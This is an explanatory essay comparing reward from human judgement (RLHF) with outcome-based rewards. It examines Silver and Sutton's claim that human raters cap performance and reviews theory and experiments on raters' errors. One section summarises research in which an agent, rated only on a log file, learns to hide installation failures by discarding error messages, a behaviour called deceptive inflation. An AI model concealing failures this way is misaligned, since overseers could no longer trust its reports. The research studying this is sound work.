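# Does training on human judgement limit AI performance more than training on outcomes?

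## What are the two training signals, and what is the ceiling claim?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In judgement-based training, a person called the overseer, sometimes with help from another AI, looks at what the system did or proposes to do, and the overseer's opinion becomes the reward. In outcome-based training, the designers compute the reward from what happened after the system acted.

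Companies have relied heavily on human judgement to turn language models into usable assistants. In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human judgement usually puts a ceiling on a system's performance, and that getting far past it requires rewards from real outcomes. A ceiling here is a level of true performance that a learner cannot exceed with a given training signal, however long it trains. Silver played a central role in developing AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games. Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner. They wrote the piece as a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book that Crouse (2025) described as forthcoming in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*. It is unclear whether the book has since been published.

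### Four ways to train a health assistant

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant, a program that connects to the user's fitness watch and gives advice. Suppose it recommends an exercise plan. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick a plan, given what it knows about the user. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numbers. The environment is whatever the assistant acts on and gets responses from, which here is the user, the user's body and the watch. In chess, the rules supply a reward because they determine whether a game is a win, a loss or a draw. No such rules exist for an exercise plan, but the developers can look for a training signal in at least four places.

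They can start by collecting plans that human trainers wrote for similar users and training the policy to reproduce them. Strictly speaking, this involves no reward. The policy learns to make the trainer's text more probable, regardless of how the plan affected the person who followed it. A base model, which is a language model before any reinforcement learning, learns the same way from an enormous amount of human writing.

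Training on expert ratings gives the assistant more freedom, because it can write a plan that no trainer would have written. An expert then reads the plan and scores it, or picks the better of two. Nobody has followed the plan yet, so the expert uses their education and experience with past clients to predict how it would affect this user. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement.

The user could then follow the plan for six weeks and report how tiring the sessions were and whether the headaches eased. This report is still an opinion, and it can be wrong because people misremember and like to please. But the user is describing something that has happened, whereas the expert was guessing what might happen.

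The watch offers a fourth signal. The developers could define the reward as, say,

reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (gain in nightly sleep) + c × (gain in weekly activity)

and let the device fill in the three measurements. Nobody rates the plan. Somebody did choose the three measurements, though, and the weights a, b and c.

Silver and Sutton count both the user's report and the watch's readings as grounded rewards, their term for signals that arise from the environment itself. A person can be part of that environment, as in the chapter's examples of a user who reports whether a cake was tasty, how fatigued a workout left them, or how much a headache hurts. Other possible grounded signals in the chapter include energy consumption, exam results, sales, "likes", and pleasure and pain. A footnote adds that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns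 entirely from experience and its interactions with humans are part of that experience. So a signal is grounded if it measures an effect of the action, whether a person or an instrument reports it.

That test is clear for cakes but less clear for much of what people ask of a chatbot. A user who gives an exercise plan a thumbs-up before trying it has prejudged the plan, but a thumbs-up for a joke is a report of its consequence, because the joke was meant to amuse. An essay or a piece of legal advice falls somewhere between. The same button can therefore collect either kind of signal, and Silver and Sutton do not discuss such cases.

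### How the two signals work in practice

The standard form of judgement-based training for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Silver and Sutton cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, and a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues on language models that follow instructions. RLHF has three stages. In the first, the developers collect comparisons by having a language model already trained on human text produce two or more answers to the same request, and asking a person which is better.

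In the second stage they train another network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each answer y to a request x a number r(x, y), and the usual assumption ties the numbers to the choices like this:

probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If two answers get equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores two points higher, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

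The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. People are no longer involved at this stage, except when the developers collect a fresh round of comparisons. For the health assistant, the reward model predicts what the expert would have said about a plan, and the expert's judgement was itself a guess about what the plan would do.

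Verifiable rewards replace both guesses with an automatic check, such as whether a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof, a program passes its tests, or a final answer matches the known one. Silver and Sutton's lead example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. Matching known answers is a less clear case of training on outcomes, because people wrote the answer key. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match experts' answers may adopt the experts' flawed assumptions.

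### The argument for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton make the argument in a few sentences, and it helps to spell it out. Write V for the real effect of a plan on the user's health and J for the score that an expert gives the plan on paper. Take two plans, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Expert's score on paper (J) | Real effect (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Brisk walk every day | 8 | 6 |
| Two hard strength sessions a week, long rests between | 5 | 9 |

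During training the assistant tries both plans. It receives 5 each time it proposes the strength plan and 8 each time it proposes the walks, so it learns to stop proposing the strength plan, even though it had found the better idea. A larger network, more computing power or another year of training would not help, since all of these make the policy better at finding what scores high on J. The assistant ends up at its ceiling, a real effect of 6. If the reward came from the watch or from the user's later report, the strength plan would overtake the walks once enough users had followed each for long enough.

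According to the chapter, the agent cannot discover better strategies that are "underappreciated by the human rater". This can happen even if the rater is competent and careful, because the argument requires only that the rater score a better plan below a worse one and that no later event correct the score.

A later remark in the chapter shows why that correction is missing. Reinforcement learning systems have traditionally learned a value function, an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from a given situation, which they revise as rewards come in. Silver and Sutton write that RLHF side-stepped the need for value functions by using human experts in place of the machine's estimates. Someone who rates an exercise plan has to make the same kind of estimate, forecasting months of consequences from a page of text. If a learned value function overrates daily walks, disappointing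 heart-rate data will lower its estimate, but nothing in the training process checks the rater's estimate against such data.

Long delays make this worse. Silver and Sutton point out that a step toward a distant goal may bring no benefit at first, or even do harm. For example, the first two weeks of strength training leave people sore. They also complain that language-model training has concentrated on short exchanges, with little carried over from one to the next. A rater of short exchanges will tend to favour whatever looks good by the end of the conversation.

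### What the chapter does and does not claim

Silver and Sutton write that reliance on prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling, a qualification that accounts of the argument tend to omit. It allows for tasks in which an expert can rank proposals correctly without waiting for the results, and the argument gives no reason to expect a ceiling on those tasks. Silver and Sutton do not say which tasks these are or how common they might be, so it is unclear how widely the claim applies.

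They are also inconsistent about this. In a later passage on reinforcement learning methods, they drop the "usually" and write that human-centred training has imposed a ceiling and that agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This claim is stronger than the first, which does not support it. A rater who underrates some good plans can still recognise others that nobody had thought of before. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof that was not yet part of human knowledge and see that it works. Only the narrower claim, about strategies that the rater underrates, has an argument to support it.

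Silver and Sutton still see a role for people in the process. They suggest that user feedback could tune how a system combines its measured signals. They also cite a hypothesis they published with colleagues in 2021, that maximising reward may be enough to produce intelligence, and note that the reward may include human feedback. They object to feedback that people give before seeing the consequences of a system's actions.

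The chapter contains no experiment that trains the same system once on ratings and once on outcomes. Its evidence is a record of successes, mostly in games and formal mathematics, where a precise reward was available from the start. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems did not extend to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards, a category that includes exercise plans. They are therefore making a prediction when they say that a health assistant with grounded rewards "should ultimately" help people more than one that an expert prejudges.

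### Copying people and satisfying them

In the same chapter, Silver and Sutton make a separate claim that imitating human data can reproduce many human abilities competently, but "in isolation" has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important topics and probably cannot. Their reasons are that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system, and that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are by definition absent from what people have already written.

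This claim works differently from the claim about judgement, although human knowledge appears as the limit in both. An assistant that only copies trainers' plans gets no credit for improving on them, because any departure from the expert's text counts as an error. If it learns from ratings instead, it gets full credit for any improvement the rater can see. Its limit is then what people can recognise as good, and people can often recognise better work than they can produce. For example, most people who can tell a well-planned training programme from a bad one could not have written the good one themselves.

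The two problems also have different remedies. Any form of reinforcement learning, including RLHF, offers some relief from the limits of imitation, because the system tries its own answers and learns from how they score. More attempts will not overcome the limits of the rater unless the scoring changes. Evidence also has to be matched to the right claim. A language model that surpassed the people whose text it learned from would count against the imitation claim, but not against the claim that raters impose a ceiling. Matching evidence to claims is difficult in practice because one model may have gone through imitation, RLHF and verifiable rewards in turn, and any of them could have caused a weakness in the finished model.

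### Who is acting on the claim

Both men have since started companies. Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever, and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its investors describe the plan more strongly than the chapter does. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* promises a "superlearner" with no pre-training or imitation, and Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* says the company's thesis is that human knowledge is itself the ceiling on intelligence. AlphaProof, by contrast, started from human proofs, and Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that a small amount of human data could support a large amount of autonomous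 learning.

Nichols (2026) reported in July, in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, that Sutton had founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they aim to build agents that learn continually from their own experience and, eventually, a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. The abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *The Oak Architecture*, describes a design in which every component keeps learning and the system plans with its own model of the world. Sutton is mostly objecting here to training a system once and then freezing it, which is a different objection from the one about raters. Neither company has announced a direct test of the rater's ceiling, which would keep the learner the same and change only the source of the reward. No paper with results from either company had come to light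 by early October 2026, but both are less than a year old, so this is weak evidence of anything.

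## When does a judge's error limit the learner?

The ceiling that a judge sets is the true value (V) of whichever strategy gets the judge's highest score (J), because long training leads the learner to that strategy. Here are three exercise plans, again with invented numbers:

| Plan | True value (V) | Judge's score (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks of a fixed length | 5 | 5 |
| Walks that get longer | 7 | 7 |
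| Strength sessions that get heavier | 10 | 4 |

The learner settles on the lengthening walks and stays at 7, three points below the best plan. The judge scores the other two plans correctly but underrates the best one. An error matters only when it changes which plan comes top, because the judge either underrates the best plan or overrates a worse one. If the judge scored the fixed walks at 1 instead of 5, the learner would still end at 7, but a score of 11 would lower the learner's result to 5.

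The ceiling here is the level a learner reaches at the end of training, and the learner can perform above that level earlier. A learner that picks among these three plans at random averages 7.3, so training it on this judge's judgements makes it slightly worse. A policy can also get worse when it optimises a flawed reward model too strongly.

### How much can the learner lose?

Suppose the judge's score is never more than ε away from the true value, for any plan the learner could propose. Call the truly best plan B and the judge's favourite F. The learner ends at F, and its loss splits into three parts:

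V(B) − V(F) = [V(B) − J(B)] + [J(B) − J(F)] + [J(F) − V(F)]

The first bracket is the amount by which the judge underrates the best plan, so it is at most ε. The second is zero or negative, because F has the highest score. The third is the amount by which the judge overrates the favourite, so it is also at most ε. The loss is therefore at most 2ε.

The loss can equal 2ε. If two plans are worth 10 and 8 and the judge is off by one point on each, both can score 9, and a learner that then picks the worse plan loses two points. In the three-plan example, ε is 6, so the bound allows a loss of 12, but the actual loss is 3.

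The bound depends on the judge's worst error, so a low average error gives little protection. A judge might be nearly perfect on the plans that people usually write and badly wrong about a few strange ones. A weak learner that only produces ordinary plans would never encounter those errors. A stronger learner searches more widely and may find the strange plans, so a judge that was good enough for one system can be too poor for its successor. But a judge who adds three points to every plan does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

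### Random error and consistent error

Now suppose that raters are right on average about the lengthening walks (7) and the strength plan (10), but individual ratings scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 3. With one rating for each plan, the worse plan scores higher about 24% of the time. With 25 independent ratings for each, its average is higher about once in 5,000 comparisons. The scatter in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a developer who can pay for enough ratings can make this kind of error as small as needed.

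Hiring more raters helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, because averaging doesn't remove an error they share. If they all learned that strength training is bad for beginners, and each deducts six points from the plan for it, 25 ratings will average close to 4 and 2,500 will average even closer. A reward model trained on those ratings will learn the same error.

Averaging can even make a model better than the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks only to predict the next move in human games from the chess site Lichess, with no reward for winning. Each network saw only games by players below a certain rating (1000, 1300 or 1500). They then tested each network against Stockfish, a chess engine, at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a network plays something other than its most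 likely move. At a temperature close to zero, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500.

The explanation is that picking the most common move works like a vote. Imagine a position in which 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six blunders. A network that reproduces these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting in which every expert contributes equally, that a network that reproduces the proportions can never beat the best expert, but one that picks the most common answer can. One of their proofs covers experts who are each good at a different part of the task and guess elsewhere. Picking the most common answer works there because the guesses are spread over many answers, while the informed answers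 fall on the same one.

The vote fails when many players make the same mistake. If 45% of them choose the same bad move and 40% find the best one, the network that always picks the most common move will play the bad one every time and do worse than the average player.

The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature from normal to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' errors vary less. They found that moves in the 1500 data were less diverse, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred in many games. They also write that the effect is not evidence that a model can find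 solutions a human expert could not. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later separated this effect, called skill denoising, from two others, skill selection and skill generalization.

So a model trained to imitate players can play better than all of them, contrary to the simplest account of imitation. But a rating of 1500 is far below master strength, and the improvement comes entirely from the players' errors cancelling out.

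### What comparisons leave out

Raters often compare two answers instead of scoring each one, and a comparison carries less information than a score. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that a learner can still recover rewards from comparisons under two assumptions. Every attempt at a task must have a true reward, and the chance of a person preferring one attempt to another must depend on the gap between the two rewards through a known formula, such as the logistic one that most reward models use. The learner picks one reference attempt, asks for a new attempt to be compared with it many times, and converts the share of wins into a reward. With the logistic formula, a new attempt that wins 73% of the time is one point better than the reference.

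To save human effort, people compare only attempts on which the remaining plausible reward functions disagree. Wang and colleagues prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs no more attempts at the task with these recovered rewards than with the true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is and does not grow with the length of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different algorithm, calling RLHF "almost no harder than classic RL".

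Both conclusions depend on their assumptions. Wang and colleagues show that the best policy can be impossible to identify if nobody knows the formula that links rewards to choices, or if the judge never makes a mistake. To see why mistakes help, suppose a risky plan leads to a great result half the time and a poor one otherwise, while a safe plan always leads to a middling result. If the great, middling and poor results are worth 10, 4 and 0, the risky plan is better on average, by 5 to 4. If they are worth 10, 6 and 0, the safe plan is better, by 6 to 5. A judge who always picks the better of two results gives the same answers in both cases, so we can't tell from them which plan is better. But if the judge makes more mistakes when the results are close, we can infer from how often the mistakes happen how far apart the results are.

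Random error is therefore useful here as long as it follows the formula, which is a demanding condition for real people. Wang and colleagues doubt that one person would rank many copies of the same pair independently, since someone asked the same question twice tends to repeat the answer. More importantly, they assume that the choices follow the true reward, which leaves out consistent error. If the judge's underlying opinion of the strength plan is 4, their method will recover that 4 very accurately, and the learner will still end up at 7.

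A judge may have no favourite, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores fits the choices. For such cases, Wang and colleagues aim for a policy, possibly a random mixture of strategies, that people would prefer at least half the time to any alternative. The learner can stop when it reaches such a policy, but this standard measures only how often people prefer the policy, and without scores there is no true value for the learner to maximise.

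Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, are more pessimistic. They study a judge who ranks every pair of answers correctly, without noise, as often as the developers like, and find that a ceiling can appear anyway. The difficulty arises because a model has limited capacity and must often use the same strategy for questions that it cannot tell apart. Here is one set of numbers that fits their example:

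| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Strategy C is best for a model that must use one strategy throughout, but correct rankings show only that C came second on all three questions. Standard RLHF in effect gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. A then gets four points, C three and B two, so the model learns A.

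Zhao and colleagues prove that no method based purely on rankings can avoid this in general. For any starting model, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies available to it. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that no such method can always select the model people would most prefer. Both proofs concern worst cases, and neither shows how often real tasks resemble them.

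To test whether this happens with language models, Zhao and colleagues studied backtracking, where a model stops partway through a problem and rechecks its work. Backtracking resembles strategy C because it wastes time on easy problems but corrects errors on hard ones. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human annotator would. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Because the annotator was a language model, the result may not apply to people. The individual choices are also hard to call mistakes, since both answers were correct and one was shorter, so the harm comes from the combined effect of many reasonable choices.

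The proposed remedy is for the judge to occasionally give a score as well as a ranking, for example by saying how much better one answer is. In theory, a small number of these scores is enough to keep the shortfall within a fixed factor. Rankings of real results would have the same problem, because it comes from the format of the feedback, not its timing.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

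Even a knowledgeable, unprejudiced judge who reasons sensibly can err consistently when their information is incomplete. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an agent that installs software for a user, while the person who rates it sees only the log file. The installation sometimes fails. The agent can let the error message appear in the log or add a standard instruction that discards error messages.

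When the log contains no message about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried it, which is harmless, or tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a log with no message scores higher than one with an error message, and the agent learns to discard error messages. This happens even though nobody meant to reward dishonesty, because the agent maximises how good its work looks to the rater, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs.

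They measure the gap between appearance and reality with two quantities. Overestimation error is how much better the rater thinks things went than they did, and underestimation error is the reverse. These match the two brackets in the bound above, where the learner lost by proposing a plan that the judge overrated or by missing one that the judge underrated. Lang and colleagues consider the case where training on appearances produces a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. They prove that the learned policy must then have at least one of two faults compared with the truly best policy. It may raise the rater's overestimation and so look better, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may reduce the rater's underestimation but do the task worse, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

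Lang and colleagues compare overjustification, the less familiar of the two, to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and has no time left to plan the next. In their software example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. A rater who distrusts the lack of output gives such installations a low score, so the agent learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. Raters who trust too much teach the agent to hide failures, but telling them to be more suspicious is not a general solution, because too little trust teaches the agent to waste effort on displaying success.

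A better remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater can see and what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the agent learned the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck. More data cannot fix the remaining failure, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Comparing logs therefore cannot reveal how the rater feels about the suppression. The algorithm also needs an accurate description of the rater's beliefs, which a researcher can write down for a simulated rater but would have to estimate for a real one.

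### Why judging can allow more than copying

Besides scoring whole plans, a judge can also score single actions during the work, and this can help a learner perform better than the judge.

Suppose the judge scores each available action by how well things would go if the learner took that action and the judge then took over. The judge's own preferred action is one of the options, so the highest-scoring action is at least as good as what the judge would have done. If the learner keeps picking the highest-scoring action instead of handing over, each choice is no worse than letting the judge continue from there. The learner therefore makes all the choices itself and does at least as well as the judge. This is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning.

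For example, a trainer plans a two-month programme for a client. The client does either walks or strength sessions in the first month, and in the second month the sessions either stay the same or get harder.

| First month | Second month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | Same | 5 |
| Walks | Harder | 7 |
| Strength | Same | 4 |
| Strength | Harder | 10 |

The trainer always starts clients on walks and, out of habit, never changes a programme, so the trainer's clients get 5. A learner that copies the trainer also gets 5. Another learner instead picks whichever action the trainer scores highest. For the first month, the trainer gives walks a 5 and strength a 4, so the learner chooses walks. These scores are correct if the programme then stays the same, as it would under the trainer. At the start of the second month, the trainer gives "same" a 5 and "harder" a 7, so the learner chooses "harder"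 and reaches 7. It does better than the trainer because it uses the trainer's knowledge more consistently than the trainer does.

The learner has still missed the 10. The trainer's score of 4 for strength was accurate for someone who would keep the sessions the same, but this learner would have made them harder. The judge's error in the first table of this section could easily have arisen in the same way, from a forecast that was correct for someone other than the learner.

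A second round fixes the problem if the scores now reflect what would happen when the learner continues. Walks would score 7 and strength training 10, so the learner would switch to strength training and reach the best result. This requires the learner to have tried enough first months of strength training to know what it would do next. It also requires an estimate of how well the improved learner would continue. One way to get that estimate is to run the learner and record the result, which is outcome-based training. Otherwise, the judge has to predict the work of a learner better than the judge, and this gets harder with every round.

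Researchers have disagreed about which forecast people make when they give feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts two methods for learning from a trainer's feedback. TAMER treats the feedback as the value of an action, assuming the learner then behaves as the trainer wants. COACH treats it as a comparison between the action and the learner's current behaviour. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, argues that COACH's assumption better describes how people respond. If so, people already give roughly the kind of score that repeated improvement needs, but they may not be able to give it accurately once the learner is better at the task than they are.

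If each score can be off by as much as ε, the learner's chosen action can be up to 2ε worse than the one the judge would choose. These losses can add up, leaving the learner as much as 2εT behind the judge after T steps.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) develops a practical version called AggreVaTe. The learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action, and then the expert takes over and finishes. The action is scored by how well the rest of the task goes. In their example of driving near a cliff, a method that only counts disagreements with the expert might learn to drive off the edge, since after that the expert does nothing difficult to imitate. A learner trained on AggreVaTe's scores would avoid the edge. Ross and Bagnell prove that with enough training the learner does nearly as well as the expert, provided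 it can choose high-scoring actions about as reliably as the expert does.

They also describe a case where this condition fails. The expert can drive a short, narrow road between cliffs, but the learner lacks the skill and should take a longer, safer road. Scores based on the expert's driving favour the narrow road, so the learner takes it and eventually falls. Much like the trainer's 4, the expert's scores were correct for the expert, but here the learner is less skilled than the judge, not more.

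*Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) treats this kind of training as one approximate round of policy improvement, which can start from any policy, even a poor one. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017), learners sometimes outperformed an imperfect expert in robot simulations and a grammar task. The score in these methods can be measured by letting the expert finish the task, whereas a human rater who reads a proposal has to predict what would follow. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use such predictions from an overseer as the reward and argue that the resulting agents can do better than imitation.

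### Is judging easier than doing?

The hope that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves relies heavily on judging being easier than doing, which is clearly true for some tasks. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Because the answer contains everything needed to check it, a judge who would never have found the factors can still score every proposal correctly, so ε is zero and there is no ceiling.

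In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo played a move now known as Move 37. Farquhar and colleagues recount that it looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. If those players had been scoring proposed moves during training, they would have taught the program not to play it. To judge a move in the middle of a game, a person has to foresee how the game will go, which is most of the skill of playing well.

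A professional who gave Move 37 a low score might even have been right in one sense. The strength of a move depends on the moves that follow it, and a human who took over from that position might have done badly. Like the trainer's 4, the low score would then be a fair estimate of how well the judge would have done from there, but a poor one for AlphaGo.

Judging an exercise plan is more like judging a Go move than checking a multiplication, because most of the evidence appears in the weeks after the user starts. Many other tasks have some parts that a judge can check immediately and others that depend on later results. A programmer can often tell by reading a colleague's code that it does what was requested, and checking this is easier than writing the code. But a fault that appears only when thousands of people use the program at once may be as hard for the reviewer to foresee as for the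 author.

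## What happens when systems are optimised for human judgement?

Few people could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to demonstrate a backflip, but almost anyone can recognise one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright by comparing 900 pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour. They didn't write a formula for a good backflip or show the robot how to do one.

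In several later experiments, systems trained on human judgement similarly outperformed the people they could have copied, or systems trained on a hand-written reward. In other experiments, the training score kept rising while the quality of the work stalled or fell. Some of these failures have nothing to do with the human judge, although the pattern resembles the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe.

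### Robots and games

A backflip has no official score, so Christiano and colleagues also used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that do. They hid the score from the learner and used it only to measure progress. People read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The rest of the method was RLHF, with people comparing new clips as the policy's behaviour changed.

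They compared this learner with two others. One used the same method, but its comparisons came from a program that always picked the clip with the higher built-in score. The other trained directly on the built-in score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the learner did slightly better than one trained on the score itself. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. On the Atari games, which were harder, 5,500 human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number from the program, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human comparisons, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

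People did better than the program in two cases. For a robot called Ant, people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to move. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, which a beginner pressing buttons at random rarely manages. Both the built-in score and the program therefore gave the learner little to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards another car, and the learner they trained beat the one trained directly on the score.

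Training on the score in Enduro does not necessarily limit performance more than training on human judgement, since a different algorithm trained on the score did about as well as the human-trained learner. The people made good driving easier to find by giving credit earlier. That matters a great deal in practice, but it is a separate question from how well a learner can eventually perform. Each result with human feedback also came from a single training run, whereas the other results were averages of three or five runs.

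The people in these experiments also had an advantage over someone who rates an exercise plan on paper, because they saw what the robot did and what happened immediately afterwards. Their judgements were only partly prejudgements, since a clip of one or two seconds shows some of an action's consequences but not the later ones.

More recent work has compared human feedback with rewards that experts designed. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings from an earlier project in which 50 people each watched an agent learn and scored its behaviour in real time. The games were bowling, searching for treasure, and hide-and-seek. People gave scores for five minutes in bowling and ten in the other games, while the agent also received an occasional reward from the game. After the people left, the agent continued to train on a reward model for another 15 or 50 minutes.

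Ji and Chen found that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. They suggest that people praise an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to reach the goal. Their method therefore compares each pair of scores only if both were given within the same five seconds, and treats small differences as ties. It trains a separate reward model on each person's comparisons and collects votes from all 50 models on which behaviour is better. It then trains a final reward model on these votes and uses that model to train the agent.

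Experts had written detailed rewards for the two harder games, treasure hunting and hide-and-seek, based on distances and on how much of the map the agent had explored. In both games, agents trained with the voting method did better than agents trained on these rewards. Voting cancels random errors, as averaging does, and without it an agent's results depended much more on who had scored the agent.

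The expert's formula measures events in the game, so it counts as an outcome-based reward, but it is also the expert's guess, made in advance, about what leads to winning. In these two games, the opinions of 50 people who watched the agent were a better guide than the formula. This is evidence that a measured reward isn't necessarily better than a judged one, though it doesn't show that people's opinions would beat a reward for winning if the agent had unlimited time to learn.

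Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) also allow for shifting standards in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. In their method, people rate one piece of behaviour at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good, and the categories can change as the agent improves. On simulated robots, the method matched or beat earlier ones that learn from ratings or comparisons. The experiments compared ways of collecting judgements, so they provide little evidence about how judgements compare with outcomes.

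### Summaries that people preferred to their own

An important early result for language models came from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, many of which include a short summary by the poster. One set of models learned to imitate these summaries. Another set started the same way and was then trained to score well on a reward model, which had learned from about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries.

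People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of an imitation-trained model ten times larger 43% of the time. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, which raters may have liked for its own sake, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length. Raters gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 45% of this model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries and 20% of those from an imitation-trained model of the same size.

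This is good evidence that a model trained on human judgement can do better than the people whose work it first copied. But those people were Reddit users summarising their own posts, not the best human writers. The experiment also could not have found a limit set by human judgement, because Stiennon and colleagues used people's preferences between summaries both to train the models and to measure their quality. Any blind spot the raters shared would have affected the training and the test in the same way.

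### Marking the steps or the answer

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because the final answer is right or wrong whatever a rater thinks of the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with feedback on the final answer, the steps, or both.

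The study used two kinds of reward model. The outcome-supervised model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the correct answer. The step-supervised model learned from labels by people who read each solution and marked the first major mistake. The results include two error rates: the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step.

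| Training | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for correct final answers, with an outcome-supervised model choosing among solutions | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from an outcome-supervised model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a step-supervised model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

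In the first two rows, the system wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer. In the third row and the last two, a reward model helped to choose the solution.

The two kinds of feedback produced almost the same number of correct final answers, but the reasoning differed more. Rewarding only correct final answers did not penalise bad steps that happened to lead to the right number, and the model trained this way made many of them. Such steps would matter in a program meant to teach children arithmetic, and checking the final answer would not reveal them.

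The outcome-supervised reward model did unexpectedly well in the fourth row. It was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its scores for individual steps agreed more closely with human judgements of those steps than with the outcomes it was trained on. Recognising sound steps may have been the easiest way to predict a correct answer. Training with this kind of reward model reduced the rate of wrong steps to 5.5%, even for a system given only five worked examples. The reward in that case came almost entirely from outcomes, but through a model that had learned something close to human judgement.

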